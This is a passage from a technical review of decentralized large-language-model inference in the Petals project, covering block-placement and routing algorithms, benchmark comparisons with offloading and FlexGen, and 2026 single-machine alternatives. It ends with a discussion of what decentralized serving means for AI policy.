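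They treated block placement and request routing as one problem, aiming to minimize the average time per token, and proved it NP-hard. The proof again uses the partition problem, this time with a two-block model in which some requests must use a slow server unless the fast servers are split evenly between the blocks. Finding the fastest arrangement would therefore also solve the partition problem.

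Their practical method has three steps:

1. Each server reserves cache memory for a planned number of simultaneous requests, *R*. It holds *M* / (*s* + *cR*) blocks, rounded down, where *M* is its memory, *s* the size of a block and *c* the size of one request's cache for one block.
2. The method ranks servers by their time per block, including a share of the network delay. The fastest servers cover the model once, in order, and the rest strengthen the blocks with the least capacity.
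3. Each request takes the fastest available chain. If more than *R* requests are running, the calculation includes the expected wait for memory.

The first step shortens queues but makes chains longer. At 4 bits, a BLOOM block takes about 1.3 GB, and its cache for one 2,048-token text takes about 0.12 GB. A server with 40 GB could hold 30 blocks if it reserved no space for caches, but only 16 if it reserved space for ten such texts. A chain would then need five of these servers to cover the model instead of three.

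If every block still fits on some server after memory is reserved, the method guarantees a maximum average time per token for up to *R* requests at once. This maximum is the computing time along the chain of fastest servers plus one round trip to each server, counted from the client farthest from it. The best arrangement may be much faster. In an example from Sun and colleagues, their method puts one block on each server, although every server could hold the whole model and handle one request alone.

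They tested the method with BLOOM on 9 and 26 emulated servers, which they made by dividing up A100s and adding artificial network delays. Requests had 20 input tokens and up to 128 output tokens, and arrived every two or ten seconds on average. Inference time per token was 60 to 80% lower than with the original Petals rules.

Most of that gain came from a shorter wait for the first token. In one typical setting, that wait fell from 276 seconds to 60, while the time for each later token fell from 1.96 seconds to 0.99. Across all 24 settings, the first token arrived 3.4 to 8.4 times sooner, but later tokens ranged from taking half as long to taking slightly longer. Sun and colleagues attribute the long waits to servers running out of cache memory. Petals had put 53 blocks on each A100, while their method put 41, leaving more memory for the cache. A lone user of a quiet swarm would therefore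 gain much less than the overall figure.

In April 2026, *Serving Chain-structured Jobs with Large Memory Footprints* (Sun, He and Hou) went further with a method that first groups servers into complete chains, putting fast servers together, and then divides the remaining cache memory among all useful chains, including ones that share servers. A central orchestrator sends each request to the fastest chain with a free slot or queues it.

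They tested it on nine emulated servers with request patterns recorded from Microsoft's Azure cloud. The times below are averages in seconds.

| Method | Total response time | Waiting | Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petals | 31.4 | 24.2 | 7.2 |
| December 2025 method | 19.8 | 12.6 | 7.2 |
| Whole model on every server | 10.0 | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| April 2026 method | 7.3 | 0.6 | 6.7 |

Again, nearly all the improvement came from less waiting. The model was Llama 2 (7B), which fits on one of these servers, and giving each server a full copy beat both Petals and the 2025 method. The models Petals was designed for are too large for this. In simulations of BLOOM, the new method reduced response times by 8 to 83% compared with the two earlier methods, depending on the servers available.

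Both methods require more control than an open swarm has. The first assigns blocks in order of speed across all servers, and the second relies on the orchestrator. The 2025 paper leaves unreliable servers to future work, and the 2026 paper leaves versions without central control. A few labs running a private swarm on machines that stay on could meet these conditions fairly easily. In a volunteer swarm, a plan built around the fastest servers could fail as soon as one of them left.

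A server can reserve cache memory on its own if it has a rough estimate of demand. In the 2025 simulations, Sun and colleagues kept Petals' placement rule and changed only the number of blocks per server, which shortened inference times in most cases, especially when demand was high. Changing only the order in which servers chose blocks, or only the routing, sometimes made Petals slower.

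## Speed compared with offloading, from the 2023 benchmarks to 2026

A volunteer who joins a swarm could instead run the whole model alone by offloading. Borzunov and colleagues measured the speed of offloading with existing software, calculated the highest speed that the hardware of the time allowed, and compared Petals with both.

### The offloading limit

At 8 bits, BLOOM's 176 billion parameters take up 176 GB. The best link between a computer's memory and its GPU that Borzunov and colleagues considered was PCIe 4.0 with 16 lanes, which carries 256 Gbit/s. Offloading copies every parameter to the GPU for each token, so one token takes at least:

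`176 GB × 8 bits per byte ÷ 256 Gbit/s = 5.5 seconds`

The speed therefore cannot exceed 0.18 tokens per second, even with an infinitely fast GPU. In practice, Microsoft's DeepSpeed library was much slower, taking about 20 seconds per token on an A100 and using only about a quarter of the link's capacity.

The limit is too low for large cards, which can keep some parameters in GPU memory between tokens. An 80 GB A100 could keep about 75 GB of BLOOM and copy only the other 101 GB, which would allow about 0.3 tokens per second. An 8 GB card could keep too little of the model for this to make much difference.

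### Testing the tenfold claim

The table gives the speeds that Borzunov and colleagues measured in 2023 for 128-token sequences, in steps per second for each client. Llama 2 (70B) ran at 4 bits and BLOOM at 8 bits in both Petals and the offloading baseline. The T4 is a data-centre card with 16 GB of memory. Software simulated the network conditions in every row but the last.

The last column compares Petals with the offloading limit. Borzunov and colleagues did not calculate a limit for Llama 2, but applying their formula to its 35 GB gives about 0.9 tokens per second.

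| Model and servers | Bandwidth, round trip | Clients | Petals | Measured offloading | Petals ÷ measured | Petals ÷ limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 3 × T4 | 1 Gbit/s, under 5 ms | 1 | 2.29 | 0.139 | 16 | 2.5 |
| Llama 2, 3 × T4 | 100 Mbit/s, 100 ms | 1 | 1.57 | 0.139 | 11 | 1.7 |
| Llama 2, 3 × T4 | 1 Gbit/s, under 5 ms | 3 | 2.02 | 0.139 | 15 | 2.2 |
| BLOOM, 3 × A100 | 1 Gbit/s, under 5 ms | 1 | 1.71 | 0.0495 | 35 | 9.4 |
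| BLOOM, 3 × A100 | 100 Mbit/s, 100 ms | 1 | 1.23 | 0.0495 | 25 | 6.8 |
| BLOOM, 10 × RTX 3090 | 1 Gbit/s, under 5 ms | 10 | 1.17 | 0.0427 | 27 | 6.4 |
| BLOOM, 10 × RTX 3090 | 100 Mbit/s, 100 ms | 10 | 0.34 | 0.0427 | 8 | 1.9 |
| BLOOM, 12 virtual servers | 100 Mbit/s, 100 ms | 1 | 0.57 | – | – | 3.1 |
| BLOOM, 14 real servers | Internet | 1 | 0.83 | – | – | 4.6 |

Borzunov and colleagues claim a speedup of "up to 10×" in their abstract and of at least ten times in their introduction. Petals was at least ten times as fast as measured offloading in every row except ten clients on slow links, where it was eight times as fast. No row shows a tenfold speedup over the fastest speed offloading could possibly reach. BLOOM on three A100s comes closest, and the 14 real servers were 4.6 times as fast as that limit.

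The measured offloading baseline for Llama 2 also looks weak. *SpecExec* (Svirschevski, May and colleagues, 2024) reports speedups over plain offloading for the same model at 4 bits. Its figures imply that plain offloading ran at about 0.68 tokens per second on an RTX 4090, and at 0.30 to 0.35 on two older cards that used PCIe 3.0, which is half as fast as the 4090's connection. The T4 also uses PCIe 3.0. If good software could reach 0.33 tokens per second on it, the advantage of Petals for Llama 2 would shrink to roughly five to seven times, which is still large but less than claimed.

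Running over a network slowed inference moderately. Three A100s in one machine, connected by Nvidia's fast NVLink, ran BLOOM at 2.46 steps per second. They ran about 30% slower when spread over a good network and 50% slower over a slow one. Latency caused nearly all of the difference between the two networks. Raising the round trip to 100 milliseconds added about 0.2 seconds per token with three servers and almost a second with twelve. Text length had a smaller effect, with speeds 3 to 15% lower at 2,048 tokens than at 128.

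The 14 real servers were in homes and university labs on two continents, as in the 2022 test. They had five types of GPU, from the RTX 3060 to the A5000, and connections of 100 to 1,000 Mbit/s. Four were behind firewalls. They ran 0.83 steps per second, up from 0.68 in 2022, so each token took 1.2 seconds. This was the most realistic test, but it had only one client and no offloading baseline on the same machines.

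The rows with ten clients are better evidence for pooling hardware, because they compare ten people sharing ten GPUs with ten people each using one alone. Each person waited more than 23 seconds per token when working alone, under a second when sharing over a fast network, and about three seconds when sharing over slow links.

### Why batches favour offloading

Offloading compares better with Petals on batches of known text, as in fine-tuning, because it loads each layer only once for the whole batch. For 64 sequences of 128 tokens, offloading with DeepSpeed on one A100 processed 152 tokens per second. Petals with three A100s processed 254 on a fast network but only 112 on a slow one. The 14 real servers processed 179, slightly above the theoretical offloading limit of 170.

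With ten clients on slow links, offloading processed 109.3 tokens per second for each client, compared with 16.8 for Petals. Borzunov and colleagues call offloading "competitive" under such conditions, which understates a more than sixfold lead. A batch of this size comes to about 117 MB at every stage, even after compression to 8 bits. Each transfer takes over nine seconds at 100 Mbit/s, and all ten clients were sending batches through the same links.

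When fine-tuning BLOOM on three A100s with a fast network, Petals processed 111 to 293 tokens per second in the forward pass and 42 to 85 in the backward pass, depending on the method and batch size. At the highest speeds, training on a million tokens would take a little over four hours.

*FlexGen* (Sheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) also uses large batches to speed up text generation. It loads a layer, runs many batches through it before loading the next, and keeps the attention caches in RAM or on disk. An optimizer determines how much of the parameters and caches to store in each kind of memory.

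The FlexGen paper compared FlexGen on one T4 with Petals on a cluster of four T4s, using OPT-30B, 512-token prompts and 32-token replies. On a fast network, FlexGen generated 7.32 tokens per second and Petals generated 2.84 per GPU. The relative gap was wider for OPT-175B, where FlexGen generated 0.69 tokens per second and Petals, spread over 24 GPUs, generated 0.08 per GPU.

But FlexGen's 7.32 tokens per second is the total for 144 texts. Each text gained a token about every 20 seconds, and the batch took more than ten minutes. In the Petals cluster, six clients each sent two texts at a time, and the four GPUs produced about 11 tokens per second in total, or nearly one per second for each text. FlexGen is therefore the better choice for processing thousands of documents, while Petals is usually better for someone waiting for a single answer.

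On slow networks, however, FlexGen sometimes finished short replies sooner. Sheng and colleagues suspect the prompt was responsible, since Petals has to send vectors for all 512 prompt tokens through every stage before it can generate the first new token. They still consider collaborative inference better when latency matters, which is compatible with Borzunov and colleagues' conclusion. The 2023 Petals paper does not cite FlexGen, although Max Ryabinin worked on both.

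### What single machines could do by 2026

Offloading has since become much faster for single users too. One reason is speculative decoding, in which a small draft model predicts the next tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. This suits offloading because copying the parameters takes so long that checking hundreds of tokens takes hardly more time than processing one.

SpecExec uses Llama 2 (7B) to build a tree of the likeliest continuations and has the 70B model score the whole tree at once. On an RTX 4090, each pass yielded an average of 13 usable tokens. The method does not change the large model's token probabilities. *SpecOffload* (2025) describes a refinement that alternates between two batches so drafting and checking can happen at the same time.

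A bigger change came from mixture-of-experts models. Their blocks contain many feed-forward networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token. The 5.5-second calculation was based on sending every parameter over the link to the GPU for each token, which mixture-of-experts models don't require.

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference*, also avoid most of the copying during generation. They keep the experts in RAM and run them on the CPUs, and use the GPU for attention and the parts that every token needs. Their machine had two server CPUs, 1.15 TB of RAM and two RTX 5090 cards. On it, with DeepSeek-R1 at 4 bits, the new system reached 28 tokens per second, compared with 22 for KTransformers and 14 for ik_llama.cpp, both older programs.

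Desktop computers whose processor and GPU share a large memory don't need a link between the two. *Profiling Large Language Model Inference on Apple Silicon* (2025) gives a memory bandwidth of about 800 GB/s for Apple's M2 Ultra chip, 25 times that of PCIe 4.0. At that rate, reading all of BLOOM at 8 bits would take 0.22 seconds, which would limit speed to about 4.5 tokens per second, compared with 0.18 over PCIe 4.0.

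The Mac Studio with an M3 Ultra chip and 512 GB of memory cost $9,499, according to ServeTheHome's *New 512GB Unified Memory Apple Mac Studio is the Local AI Play*. AppleInsider reported a test of DeepSeek-R1 on this machine in March 2025. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Scientific Paper Search* (2026), GLM-4.7, with 355 billion parameters, was too large for two 40 GB A100s but fit on the same type of Mac. Nvidia's smaller DGX Spark has 119 GiB of shared memory at about 273 GB/s. *Benchmarking locally hosted language models for journal editorial work* (2026) describes tests on it with models of up to 81 GB.

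A thin laptop can now run a very large model, though slowly. In *DeepInfer-Mac*, Li (2026) stored 338 GiB of parameters on the internal drive of a MacBook Air with 24 GB of memory and loaded experts on demand.

| Model | Hardware | Tokens per second | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70B), 4 bits | RTX 4090, offloading | 5.66 | Svirschevski and colleagues |
| Llama 2 (70B), 4 bits | RTX 3090, offloading | 3.68 | Svirschevski and colleagues |
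| Llama 2 (70B), 4 bits | RTX 4060, offloading | 3.28 | Svirschevski and colleagues |
| Llama 2 (70B), 4 bits | RTX 2080 Ti, offloading | 1.86 | Svirschevski and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B), 8 bits | Two server processors, 1.15 TB RAM, RTX 5090 | 21.5 | Wang and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B), 4 bits | Same machine | 28 | Wang and colleagues |
| Kimi K2 (1 trillion) | Same machine | 22.4 | Wang and colleagues |
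| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | Mac Studio, 512 GB | 17–18 | AppleInsider |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (about 750B) | MacBook Air, 24 GB | 0.21–0.72 | Li |

The Mac Studio ran a model nearly four times the size of BLOOM about twenty times faster than the 14 servers had run BLOOM in 2023. Part of this gain comes from the model, which needs less computation per token, and a swarm running it would benefit too. But the servers would still have to store every expert, and the network delay would stay the same. For anyone who can afford such a machine, it is now the better choice. A swarm still makes sense for people who own only small GPUs and want to run a model too large for any one of them.

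Speculative decoding could also help a swarm, because several tokens would share one trip through the chain, but the gains so far are small. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (Cunningham, 2026) reports tests on models split between a local RTX 3090 and a cloud A100, with a round trip of about 80 milliseconds. The method takes its guesses from the model's own earlier attempts instead of a draft model. It raised the speed of Mistral 7B from 8.3 to at most 9.3 tokens per second, and that of the 12-billion-parameter Mistral NeMo from 8.0 to at most 8.7.

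Each trip yielded only 1.2 to 1.3 usable tokens on average, and the method was slightly slower than ordinary generation for creative writing. Cunningham estimates 8 to 9 tokens per second for a 70B model but did not test one, and his setup has a single remote server instead of a chain. A draft model like SpecExec's would probably save more trips, but for BLOOM, a tree of 128 guesses would add about 0.15 seconds per transfer at 100 Mbit/s, and the client would need a GPU for drafting.

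### The public swarm

According to the release notes on Ecosyste.ms, the public Petals swarm ran Llama 2 (70B) at up to 5 to 6 tokens per second in mid-2023, more than twice the best speed in the paper. By then the developers had switched to 4-bit parameters, which they found about twice as fast as 8-bit ones. In September 2023 they added Falcon 180B on the day of its release, and it ran at about 2 tokens per second in their chatbot.

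A later copy of the project's introduction on Ecosyste.ms lists a speed of up to 4 tokens per second for Falcon 180B. It also lists Llama 3.1 405B as available, but gives no speed for it. Storing one copy of that model at 4 bits per parameter would take at least nine 24 GB GPUs, and attention caches would require more.

Borzunov and colleagues foresaw that there might be too few volunteers, because people can use the swarm without running a server. They proposed reward points, which server owners could spend on faster service or exchange for other rewards. The project's introduction offers people who host ten or more blocks only a modest incentive, a name or link on the swarm's status page.

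As of April 2025, the developers had last changed the code on 7 September 2024, so active development had apparently stopped. The public swarm may still have been running, since volunteers can keep servers online without new code.

### Does this weaken the case for centralized control?

Clark argued in December 2023 that most AI policy assumes companies will train large models on supercomputers, and that large, densely connected groups of computers will serve them to users. He thought Petals showed that the assumption about serving could be false, and he expected fine-tuning to become decentralized as well.

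The measured speeds support the argument about model serving for small groups. Fourteen scattered machines could run one of the largest open models for one user willing to wait, but they could hardly have replaced a commercial service. In the test with ten RTX 3090s, the ten clients together received about 12 tokens per second on a fast network and 3.4 on a slow one. Eight A100s running BLOOM without Petals produced about 100 tokens per second by generating 32 texts at once.

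The reported fine-tuning speeds are high enough for small projects, but they come from three A100s on a fast network. Offloading already let a single owner process training batches at similar speeds, so decentralized fine-tuning did not depend on Petals. The machines of 2025 and 2026 challenge the assumption about serving more strongly, because one person can now run a very large open model at a comfortable speed without a network.

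Decentralized serving has meanwhile grown among institutions. *OpenTela* (Yao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that joins separately managed research clusters without a central coordinator. In 22 months, the network served 15 billion tokens to more than 1,000 researchers. The clusters run ordinary serving software on their own GPUs, only signed copies of OpenTela can join, and users can restrict their requests to providers they trust. The network is decentralized in Clark's sense, but a regulator could find its operators far more easily than the owners of the machines in a volunteer swarm.
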